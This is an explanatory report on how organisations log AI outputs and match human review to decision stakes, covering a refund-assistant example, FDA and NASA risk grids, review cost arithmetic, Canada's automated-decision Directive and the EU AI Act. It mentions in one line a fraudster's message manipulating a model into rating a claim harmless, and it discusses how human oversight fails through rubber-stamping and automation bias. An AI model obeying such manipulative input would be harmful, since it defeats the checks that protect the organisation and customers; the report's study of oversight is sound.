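# Logging AI outputs and matching human review to the stakes of each decision

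## What is logged, who reviews, and how stakes set the effort

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions usually keep records of what the system did and have people check some of its outputs. Telemetry is the data the system records automatically while it runs: its inputs, its outputs, the actions it takes and people's reviews of them. The stored entry for one output or action is a log record, and a good one has enough detail to reconstruct what happened and who approved it. Reviewers are slower and more expensive than the software they check, so an organisation with a busy system has to choose what they review. The usual principle is to put more effort into reviewing decisions that could do more harm if they were wrong.

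### From log record to review

For example, an online shop might use an AI assistant that can grant refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The assistant looks up the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy and pays the money back. The log stores the message and photograph, the order data and policy text the model received, the version of the model and its instructions, the refund amount and the time. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide for company AI systems, that engineers have to design this traceability in from the start and cannot add it later.

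Nobody at the shop sees the kettle refund before it is paid. But when another customer asks for $900 for a laptop that never arrived, a fixed rule in the software holds the payment and puts the case in a queue. An employee reads the message, the delivery data and the proposed refund, then approves or refuses it. An employee who suspects organised fraud escalates the case, which means passing it to a more expert or more senior reviewer. The employee's name, the decision and the time are added to the log record.

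The laptop case has a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The shop could instead have a human on the loop, letting every payment go out without approval while a supervisor watches a dashboard and halts the assistant if refunds to one address suddenly multiply. Or it could have an auditor read last week's refunds on Monday morning.

Only review before the decision can prevent the loss, but it makes the customer wait. Supervision during operation limits how long a fault lasts. Review afterwards is too late for a wrong refund unless the shop can get its money back, but it takes little effort when done in batches, and it can expose a faulty instruction before it affects later refunds. When to review therefore depends a good deal on whether a mistake can be reversed. Review beforehand matters more for a hospital dose, which cannot be taken back,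 than for a refund that a shop can correct a week later.

If nobody checks an AI system's outputs, the organisation is left with the system's own error rate. Checking everything also fails, though less obviously. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud computing business for builders of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), lists requiring human approval for every action as a design mistake, because reviewers tire and start giving "rubber-stamp approvals". An employee who has already approved 300 sound refunds that day will probably read the next one less carefully than the first.

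Fatigue is part of the trouble, and so is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a legal commentary by Htin, cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot guide even after it had malfunctioned. People also get worse at spotting anomalies the longer they monitor something that rarely fails, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes while the autothrottle malfunctioned. Neither case closely resembles reviewing refund claims or shows how often a tired clerk misses a bad one, but both suggest that a human on the loop is weakest when a normally reliable system breaks down. That person may still take the blame, a position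 that Htin, following other scholars, calls the "moral crumple zone".

### Consequence, error and influence

Decision consequence is the harm that would follow if a decision were wrong. It depends on the size of the loss, whether it can be reversed, and how many people it affects. A mistaken $900 refund is a bigger loss than a mistaken $40 one, but a wrong sentence in the assistant's instructions may deserve more attention than either because it affects every customer who writes in.

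Decision consequence leaves out how likely a mistake is. The assistant might get one kettle claim in ten wrong without doing much harm. Decision consequence also leaves out how much the AI's output counts towards the decision, which engineers call model influence. If staff settle laptop claims from the courier's signature and barely glance at the assistant's suggestion, a wrong suggestion will seldom lead to a wrong decision.

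The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) pairs model influence with decision consequence. It covers AI models that supply evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence is the significance of an adverse outcome from an incorrect decision. Companies rate the two independently and combine them into "model risk".

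Two invented cases illustrate the method. In a drug trial, a model picks out participants at low risk of a life-threatening reaction, who then go home instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model alone decides and a mistake could kill, so its influence, the consequence of an error and the overall risk are all high. In a factory, an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check the fill level. A wrong volume would have serious consequences, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium.

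The FDA took the idea from engineering. In a footnote, the agency credits V&V 40, a standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The FDA had already used that standard in its 2023 guidance on device simulations, which excluded standalone AI models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* noted. The 2025 draft therefore applied the pairing to a kind of model that ASME had not designed it for. In June 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft, not for implementation.

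NASA published the same two quantities, influence and consequence, before ASME did, though that does not establish that ASME's committee took the idea from NASA. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) goes back to 2008 and to the reviews that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and by the 2016 revision NASA was tying the standard's use to both quantities. The current version has a grid of 25 boxes. Consequence runs from negligible to catastrophic, and influence runs from negligible to "controlling", where the simulation is the only information available. Projects in the six red boxes are clear candidates for the full standard, managers have discretion over those in the yellow boxes, and little compels anyone to apply it to those in the green. Projects with a catastrophic consequence are never in a green box, even when the simulation's influence is negligible.

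The FDA's version of decision consequence is broader than the definition above, because the agency asks companies to consider the probability of the adverse outcome as well as its severity. This makes it easy to confuse the chance that a decision is wrong with the chance that a wrong decision causes harm. For example, a participant sent home by mistake may never have the reaction. The clearest approach is to include the chance of harm in the consequence, by taking the average loss per wrong decision, and to estimate the chance of a wrong decision separately.

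Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use a similar grid to match a form of oversight to each level of risk. They rate bank loans high on both influence and consequence, so they assign a "human in command", who makes the final decision and can suspend the system. They assign a human in the loop to forecasts of which students will struggle, and a human on the loop to appointment scheduling at a clinic. These are illustrations, without data on whether the extra oversight caught anything. The grid also doesn't account for how good the reviewer is, so a careful loan officer and a distracted one count as the same safeguard.

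### When a review is worth its cost

A little arithmetic brings the reviewer in. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the average loss if a wrong output takes effect, and c the cost of one review. Let d be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer stops. Without review, the expected loss per output is p × L. With review, the errors that slip past still cost p × (1 − d) × L, and the review itself costs c. Review therefore pays when

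p × d × L > c.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 2% of refunds wrong, reviewers stop 60% of the wrong ones, and a review takes $3 of staff time. (All the figures for the shop are invented.) Then p × d is 0.012, and a review is worth its cost when a mistake would cost more than $3 / 0.012, or $250. The kettle refund goes through without review, and the laptop refund goes to a reviewer. If the reviewers grow careless and d drops to 0.15, the threshold rises to $1,000 and the laptop refund no longer merits a review.

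In that last result, the shop gets very little for its $3, but the laptop refund is no safer to automate than before. The shop could cap what the assistant may pay, reduce the error rate, or help its reviewers do better. AWS advises showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data behind the proposed action and its possible consequences, with the deciding factors at the top. Htin favours deliberate friction, such as a sentencing system in which judges must enter their own reasoning before they see the computer's risk score.

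American courts use a similar inequality to decide negligence. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Htin argues that the formula fails for a doctor who must verify an AI tool that finds tumours humans cannot see, because the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity". The difficulty seems more ordinary if the formula includes the catch rate, d. The doctor can inspect the scan with modest effort, but d is close to zero, so the inspection would prevent almost no harm.

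Reviewers also overturn outputs that were right. Say they wrongly refuse 5% of sound refunds (their false positive rate, f), and each wrongful refusal costs the shop K = $50 in complaints and lost custom. The condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K.

The extra term comes to $2.45 per review, which raises the threshold from $250 to about $454. The case for review weakens further if wrongful refusals cost more on larger claims, as they may well for a customer who is owed $900. With these figures, review loses money at every refund size once refusing a good claim costs more than about a quarter as much as paying a bad one. Good claims outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of wrongful refusals outweighs the errors caught.

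For the same reason, the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, is a poor measure of their work. The reviewers in this example would override 6.1% of refunds, which looks diligent, but four in five of those overrides would be mistakes. A seeded test is a better measure. The shop adds refunds it knows are wrong to the queue and counts how many the reviewers stop.

So far we have assumed that the shop can hire as many reviewers as the rule calls for. If it has staff to check only 200 of 4,000 refunds a day, the rule becomes a ranking by loss prevented per minute of reviewer time. Suppose a $2,000 claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and takes ten minutes to review, while a $400 claim has a 5% chance and takes four. At a catch rate d of 0.6, and ignoring wrongful refusals, each review prevents $12 of loss on average. The $400 claim goes first because reviewing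 it prevents $3 of loss a minute, compared with $1.20 for the $2,000 claim. The ranking holds only while d stays the same. A manager who responds to a backlog by demanding faster reviews lowers the catch rate for every case, including those at the top of the list.

### Review tiers and random sampling

Calculating all this for every output is rarely practical, so organisations sort decisions into review tiers, and every decision in a tier gets the same amount of human checking. As a baseline for agents, AWS suggests that operations that only read data run without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If no reviewer answers in time, the case should go to someone else or the system should block the action.

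AWS also insists on using fixed rules, not a language model, to make the final decision on each request's tier. A fraudster could write a message to the shop that manipulates a model into rating the claim as harmless.

Tiers this coarse can waste money on review. A shop that followed the baseline literally would send the kettle refund to a reviewer because a refund is a financial transaction, and would spend $3 to prevent an expected loss of 48 cents. However, AWS allows a reviewer to approve a narrow, routine pattern once and let later matches through, if the organisation can audit and revoke the permission.

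Whether a decision grants or refuses a request matters as well as its type. If the assistant wrongly pays for a kettle, the shop loses $40. If it wrongly refuses, the customer bears the loss and may not know why the request was refused. The customer may also never complain, and then the error doesn't appear in the shop's figures. One response is to let software grant requests by itself but have a person make any refusal. The case for this is stronger at a benefits office or an insurer, where a refusal can leave somebody without a month's rent or an operation.

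The arrangement has weak points. A decision that favours the applicant can harm someone else, as when an agency licenses an unsafe driver. Fraudsters will look for claims that the software pays without human review. People who review refusals also see cases that the software has already marked as doubtful, which encourages automation bias.

Even the lowest tier, where outputs take effect without anyone checking them first, needs some review. The shop put kettle refunds there because it believes that 2% of refunds are wrong and that a mistake costs $40. If nobody ever checks a kettle refund, the shop won't find out if either belief is false. Many organisations route cases by an automated confidence score, which makes the problem worse because a model's confident mistakes go to the tier without reviewers. Badagi and colleagues accept confidence thresholds but want people to also review a random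 sample of outputs, regardless of score, to catch kinds of failure that the automated checks do not yet cover.

A random sample with no errors puts an upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n when q is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if reviewers check 300 random kettle refunds and find no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. With 3,000 error-free refunds, the bound falls to 0.1%.

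The calculation assumes that the reviewers spot every error in the sample. If they catch 60%, the 300 clean refunds show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%, and if they catch 15%, the bound is a nearly useless 6.7%. Even if reviewers catch every error, it takes 30,000 clean outputs to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Sampling suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, but it can't replace a check beforehand when a rare mistake could kill somebody.

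### The state of practice in 2026

Few organisations may be able to fill in these numbers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what practitioners find hard about monitoring AI after release. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 participants from companies, universities and other bodies. It does not count how many organisations keep logs or review outputs, and its literature search stopped in June 2025, which is a long time ago in the development of AI agents.

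The most general complaint was that no trusted standards exist for monitoring methods or tools. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how to respond to an anomaly. Logging is fragmented when a system runs across many machines and services. In the shop's case, the records of one refund might be split between the model's provider, the order database and the payment company. Rao and colleagues also list telemetry as underused, since organisations collect the data but learn too little from it about how people use their systems.

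Several of the other gaps affect the terms of the rule. Estimating p requires knowing which outputs were wrong, but the labels that would show this are often late, expensive or missing. Estimating L requires knowing who relies on the system, and one participant pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. Participants also raised the added cost of a human in the loop, and some researchers doubt that people can keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Closer monitoring also reduces privacy, since the logs may hold personal data.

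Rao and colleagues leave open how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate, and whether monitoring should follow risk at all. One participant asked, "Should [monitoring] be risk-based, or tailored to the use case?" These options overlap because risk depends largely on what people use the output for, such as issuing a refund or setting a drug dose. The FDA and NASA had already written the principle of following risk into their grids, but practitioners were still debating it in 2025.

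## How Canada's government ties human review to an impact score

Since 2019, the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required Canada's federal departments to score each of their automated systems for risk before using it. The score determines how much human involvement the system needs. The European Union's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses. The Canadian Directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that writes management rules for the rest of the government. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. That includes simple if-then rules as well as machine learning, and tools that only advise an officer.

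New systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists three rounds of amendments. The 2021 round followed feedback from stakeholders. In April 2023 the government widened the scope and added measures on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review. The June 2025 amendments aimed to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring.

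*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out the Secretariat's plans for that last round, with the 2023 wording beside the proposed wording. The subsection numbers that the Secretariat cited in May 2026 don't match those in the proposal, so the final text is not identical to it. A duty that is the same in the 2023 text and the proposal very probably still applies.

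### How answers become a level

Departments get their score from an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A team fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and the department publishes the second result. The 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

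The risk answers can add up to 169 points. Up to 55 come from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal or classified information. Up to 52 come from questions about impact, which cover people's rights, health and economic interests, the environment, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The rest come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). An algorithm that is hard to explain scores higher.

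A department can earn up to 77 mitigation points by consulting people, checking its data, keeping audit trails, protecting privacy and giving clients a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80% of them, which means 62 points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. With 61 points it deducts nothing. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, the final percentage is

R / 169 when M < 62, and 0.85 × R / 169 when M ≥ 62.

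Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

The discount can determine whether a person has to be involved at all. A risk score between roughly 86 and 100 puts a system at Level III without the discount and at Level II with it, and a person must make the final decision only at Level III and above. So a department that keeps good audit trails and consults widely can be allowed to leave a decision to software. One argument for this is that good records and an easy appeal make errors easier to find and undo. But an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses still has to notice the error and appeal.

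The Directive also defines the levels in words. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are reversible and brief. Level II decisions have a moderate impact that is likely reversible and short-term. Level III decisions have a high impact that can be difficult to reverse and is ongoing, and Level IV decisions have a very high impact that is irreversible and perpetual. These definitions are close to decision consequence as defined earlier, but the level depends on the points, which also measure many other things. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would get 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but it is odd that the data questions can add more points than the impact questions. The 2024 proposal added the system's context and data to the verbal definitions, which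 brings them closer to the scoring.

The instructions also tell teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for the risk questions, it makes a system look safer the less its team knows about it.

### What each level requires

Under both the 2023 text and the 2024 proposal, a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The table lists the main duties in the 2023 text.

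| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None required | None required | Human intervention at specific points; a person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
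| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the civil servant who runs the department. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so a Level IV system needs political approval before it can start.

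The Secretariat's 2024 proposal extended the notice and training requirements to Level I and required an assistant deputy minister, a senior official in the department, to approve systems at Levels I and II. It also removed departments' option to publish a system's specifications in a journal instead of consulting experts.

The wording on human involvement also became more demanding. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would have to review its outputs "for accuracy and appropriateness". Under the 2023 wording, an official could comply by approving every recommendation without reading it. Neither version requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors or calls for testing them with planted errors, so a department can comply without knowing whether its reviewers stop any.

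Under the Directive, human review depends on the stakes, but record-keeping requirements hardly vary by impact level. Under the 2023 text, every department must document its system's decisions, keep the data traceable and store all released versions of any proprietary software. The proposal added a log of complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and required departments to use it to correct faults.

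### Visitor visas and work permits

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has used the scheme more than any other department. In 2018 it began a pilot that sorted online visitor visa applications from China, as its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* describes. It later extended the sorting to all visitor visa applications from overseas. The software identifies routine files and distributes the rest among officers by complexity. An application may count as routine if Canada approved the same person for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

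In a routine case, the software approves eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the conditions for the visa. An officer then assesses admissibility, which depends on matters such as security and criminal records, and makes the final decision to approve or refuse. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* confirms that only officers can refuse applications. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a member of Parliament, lists the system's assessment with the department's six other published assessments, all at Level II.

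IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) shows how a similar system for work permits got its score. The assessment covers two tools that handle applications from people already in Canada, one for recent graduates' permits and one for other work permits. Like the visitor visa system, the tools approve eligibility in routine cases and leave the final decision to officers. They never refuse an application or recommend a refusal. Staff wrote all of the tools' rules without using machine learning.

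The tools scored 52 risk points, 22 of them from the data questions. Using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems added 4 points each. The impact section added 20, including 4 because the assessments require judgement or discretion and 4 because one part of the department built the tools and another uses them. The size, duration and reversibility of the harm together accounted for 8 of the 52 points.

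IRCC answered yes when asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added 4 points. That number is still low because the department rated the impact on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", at 1 point each. It reasoned that the tools can only sort applications and help people get approved. Officers make the refusals, and a refused applicant has 90 days to reapply and can go to the Federal Court.

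The reasoning works for the automated approval, which can't hurt the applicant even when it is wrong, but it is weaker for the sorting. Officers receive a spreadsheet that shows which pile the tool put each application in, and they may take placement in the complex pile as a sign that something is wrong. IRCC tries to prevent this automation bias through training, neutral presentation and a manual explaining that the piles don't indicate risk. Staff also monitor whether officers reach the same positive findings as the tools. This can expose wrong approvals, but it wouldn't reveal that an officer refused someone because of the pile they were in.

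IRCC also developed the visitor visa system partly from past applications. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, warned a parliamentary committee that the technology may pick up bias from officers' earlier decisions.

The work permit tools earned 35 mitigation points, too few for the discount, so the score stayed at 52 and the level at II. Level II required IRCC to consult at least one expert, analyse how the tools might affect people of different genders and backgrounds, post a notice, explain each refusal and give staff documentation. IRCC did not need special approval. According to the form, "Decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement."

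So the Directive did not make IRCC keep its officers. Would it have done so if the tools had issued refusals? On the 2026 scale, raising the impact section from 20 points to its maximum of 52 would bring the total to 84 out of 169. That is 49.7%, still Level II. The comparison is rough, because the questionnaire has changed since 2023 and automated refusals might raise other answers too. Still, it suggests that applicants owe the human check on refusals mainly to the department's own design. (Some American rules on health insurance write a similar split into law and reserve denials for medical professionals.)

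A temporary scheme for Ukrainians fleeing the war was also rated Level II, but its software issued some final approvals without an officer, so Level II evidently allows quite different arrangements for approvals. As with the visas, IRCC left all refusals to officers.

### One score per system

The Directive assigns a level to each system, and that level applies to every decision the system handles. A tourist who wants to see Niagara Falls and a woman who wants to see her dying father in Toronto both apply for a visitor visa. Their applications get the same level, even though a wrong refusal would harm the woman far more.

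IRCC varies its effort from one application to the next according to complexity. In the earlier inequality, this means the triage roughly follows p, the chance of an error, while the department estimates the loss L only once, for the whole system. The woman's file gets a closer look if it is complicated, not because the visit matters so much to her. This does little damage while the software can only approve eligibility, but it would matter much more if the system also refused people.

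Departments also score themselves. The official responsible for a program is responsible for its assessment too, and has an interest in a low level because it brings fewer duties. All seven of IRCC's results were at the highest level that doesn't require a person to make the final decision. That might be because IRCC builds cautious systems that only approve, or because its staff know where the threshold is, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

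Peer review, the main outside check, applies from Level II, but under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments contact and select their own reviewers. For International Experience Canada, a work permit program, the reviewers were data scientists at the foreign ministry. They worked from documents that IRCC had supplied, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. The National Research Council wrote its review of the visitor visa system in 2018, before the Directive existed. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that this review doesn't cover everything in the Directive.

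Some systems never get an impact score. Many travellers who don't need a visa apply for an electronic travel authorization, and for some of them, software approves their eligibility and admissibility and makes the final decision to approve the application. IRCC has not assessed this system because it predates the rule. The system arguably needs assessment more than the visa triage does, since an officer makes every final decision on visas that go through triage.

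IRCC also considers an assessment unnecessary for the tools that sort study permit and seasonal farm worker applications, reasoning that they neither make nor recommend a decision. That is debatable, since the Directive also covers any "related assessment about a client". The answer depends largely on whether the sorting influences officers, and without an assessment the public has little information to judge that.

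### Compliance

When the member of Parliament asked in September 2023 whether anyone had broken the Directive, IRCC replied that neither the department nor any employee had been found non-compliant. It said it had received a perfect score on the Directive in the latest Management Accountability Framework, a government scorecard for how well departments are run. An immigration official also told a parliamentary committee that the department's models comply, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

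These are the department's own assurances. They are plausible because most Level II duties require publishing or documenting something, which is easy to verify. But a department could meet all of these duties while its officers missed most of the software's wrong approvals.

The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper by the Secretariat's staff that does not state the government's official view, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. In the fourth review, which led to the 2025 amendments, the Secretariat asked for feedback on its recommendations and proposed changes, according to its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Under the 2024 proposal, a senior official would approve a summary of how each system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat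 before launch. The Secretariat would monitor how departments apply the rules and publish an annual summary.

How many systems should have been assessed is also unclear. In 2025 the government published the first version of a register of its AI systems. According to the Government of Canada, officials compiled it from the published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions, access to information requests and other existing records. Some of the systems without published assessments probably have nothing to do with decisions about clients and so don't need one. But six years after the Directive took effect, its assessments did not give the government a full list of the AI it was using.

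## What the EU AI Act requires of logs and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes a system as either high-risk or not, mostly according to what its provider intends it for. It has no scoring questionnaire like Canada's. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, and none will apply before December 2027.

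### Which uses count as high-risk

The *Article 6* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act sets out two routes into the high-risk class. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The second route covers uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) gives biometric identification and vocational training as examples.

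An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This criterion is close to what the FDA and NASA call model influence. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, but doesn't need prior approval.

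The exemption for preparatory work resembles the Canadian immigration department's argument that its sorting tools neither make nor recommend decisions. The EU exemption is narrower, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that sorts applicants by evaluating their personal details would probably not qualify.

The Act classifies the whole system, as Canada's levels do, so a routine case and a life-changing one get the same label. The class also depends on the provider's own description, since the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from the intended purpose that the provider specifies. That page still refers to the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft, although Article 6 made them due by 2 February 2026.

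### New dates and late standards

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union published it on 24 July 2026, and it is now in force. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. Some recent publications still use the old date. For example, *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, wrongly states that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

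The delay happened mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards will explain how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The standards were still to come in July 2026, so providers had no officially recognised list of events to log.

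The Commission wanted the duties to apply only after it had confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if the logging standard is late again. Until then, providers can work from the Act's general wording and from national guidance such as the *Human Oversight Guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency.

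The omnibus did not change the articles on logging and oversight, but it may reduce the number of systems they apply to. A component that only provides convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission can also limit the logging and oversight duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

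A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches in November 2027 could therefore sell a system without the required logging for some time. How long will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change, since developers update many AI systems every few months.

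### Logs, retention and oversight

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. For most systems the Act doesn't list the fields to record, so the provider has to work out which events serve those purposes.

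Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

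Six months may be too short for some decisions. If a college rejects a student in March, she might not discover until the following winter that the software misread her certificate. The Act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which probably means keeping logs for longer in such cases.

The words "under their control" also matter when the software runs on a supplier's servers. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns deployers against relying on the supplier to keep the logs, because the system may outlast the contract. A vendor has an interest in giving this warning, but a deployer that cannot export its logs would have trouble investigating an old decision after switching suppliers.

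The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This matches review to the stakes in general terms, without setting levels or thresholds. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

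Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Otherwise it can largely organise oversight as it likes. Since Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, a human on the loop could be enough for many high-risk systems.

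### Two people for a biometric match

The clearest example of the Act requiring more review for higher-stakes decisions is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station camera with a watchlist. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. The reason, given in a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match has significant consequences for the person concerned. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

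The benefit depends on the reviewers checking each match "separately". Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent. One reviewer would let through 40 of 100 wrong matches. Two would let through 16, because both have to miss the error (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match and simply agrees, the number stays near 40. A second check also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, the two together reject almost 10%.

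The logging rules are stricter here too. At a minimum, the system must record:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database it searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

These fields help someone reconstruct a wrongful identification, but they can't be used to measure how often the system fails to recognise a person on the watchlist, because the minimum covers only inputs that produced a match. Recording every face would fill that gap but would mean storing images of thousands of passers-by.

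The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments can therefore waive the second reviewer in some of the cases with the most at stake, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

Police face other checks when they search recorded material for a suspect or convicted person. They must have authorisation, no later than 48 hours after starting, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. The first identification of a potential suspect is exempt if it rests on objective facts linked to the offence. Police must document every use, and they may not take a decision that harms someone legally based on the system's output alone. Authorisation to search doesn't show whether the resulting match is right.

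### A sample log record

Outside biometrics, organisations have to design the record themselves. Consider an invented nursing college that uses software to recommend which applicants to admit. Education is on the Annex III list, and the college requires a person to approve every refusal. One entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of output | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 |
| Model version | Admissions model 4.2, entry rules of 1 February 2028 |
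| Input reference | Application 58213, second version, in the admissions archive |
| Output | Refuse: mathematics grade below the minimum |
| Confidence | 0.91 |
| Review tier and reason | Approval before decision, because the output is a refusal |
| Shown to the reviewer | Full application, proposed refusal, stated reason and confidence |
| Reviewer | Officer A-17, authorised to overrule |
| Decision and reason | Overruled at 15:20: foreign certificate meets the minimum |
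| Action taken | Offer sent 15 March 2028, 09:05 |

The software gave a wrong output with high confidence, so this applicant would have lost her place if the college had sent only low-confidence outputs to its staff. The record should include the reason for the review tier so that an auditor can check both the routing rule and the model.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes a model's output from the decision and the action that follow it, as does the table. Someone reading a log of only the offer wouldn't see the model's mistake, and the output alone would suggest that the college had refused her. By logging all three, the college can search for other foreign certificates that version 4.2 rejected and find applicants whose reviewers weren't as careful.

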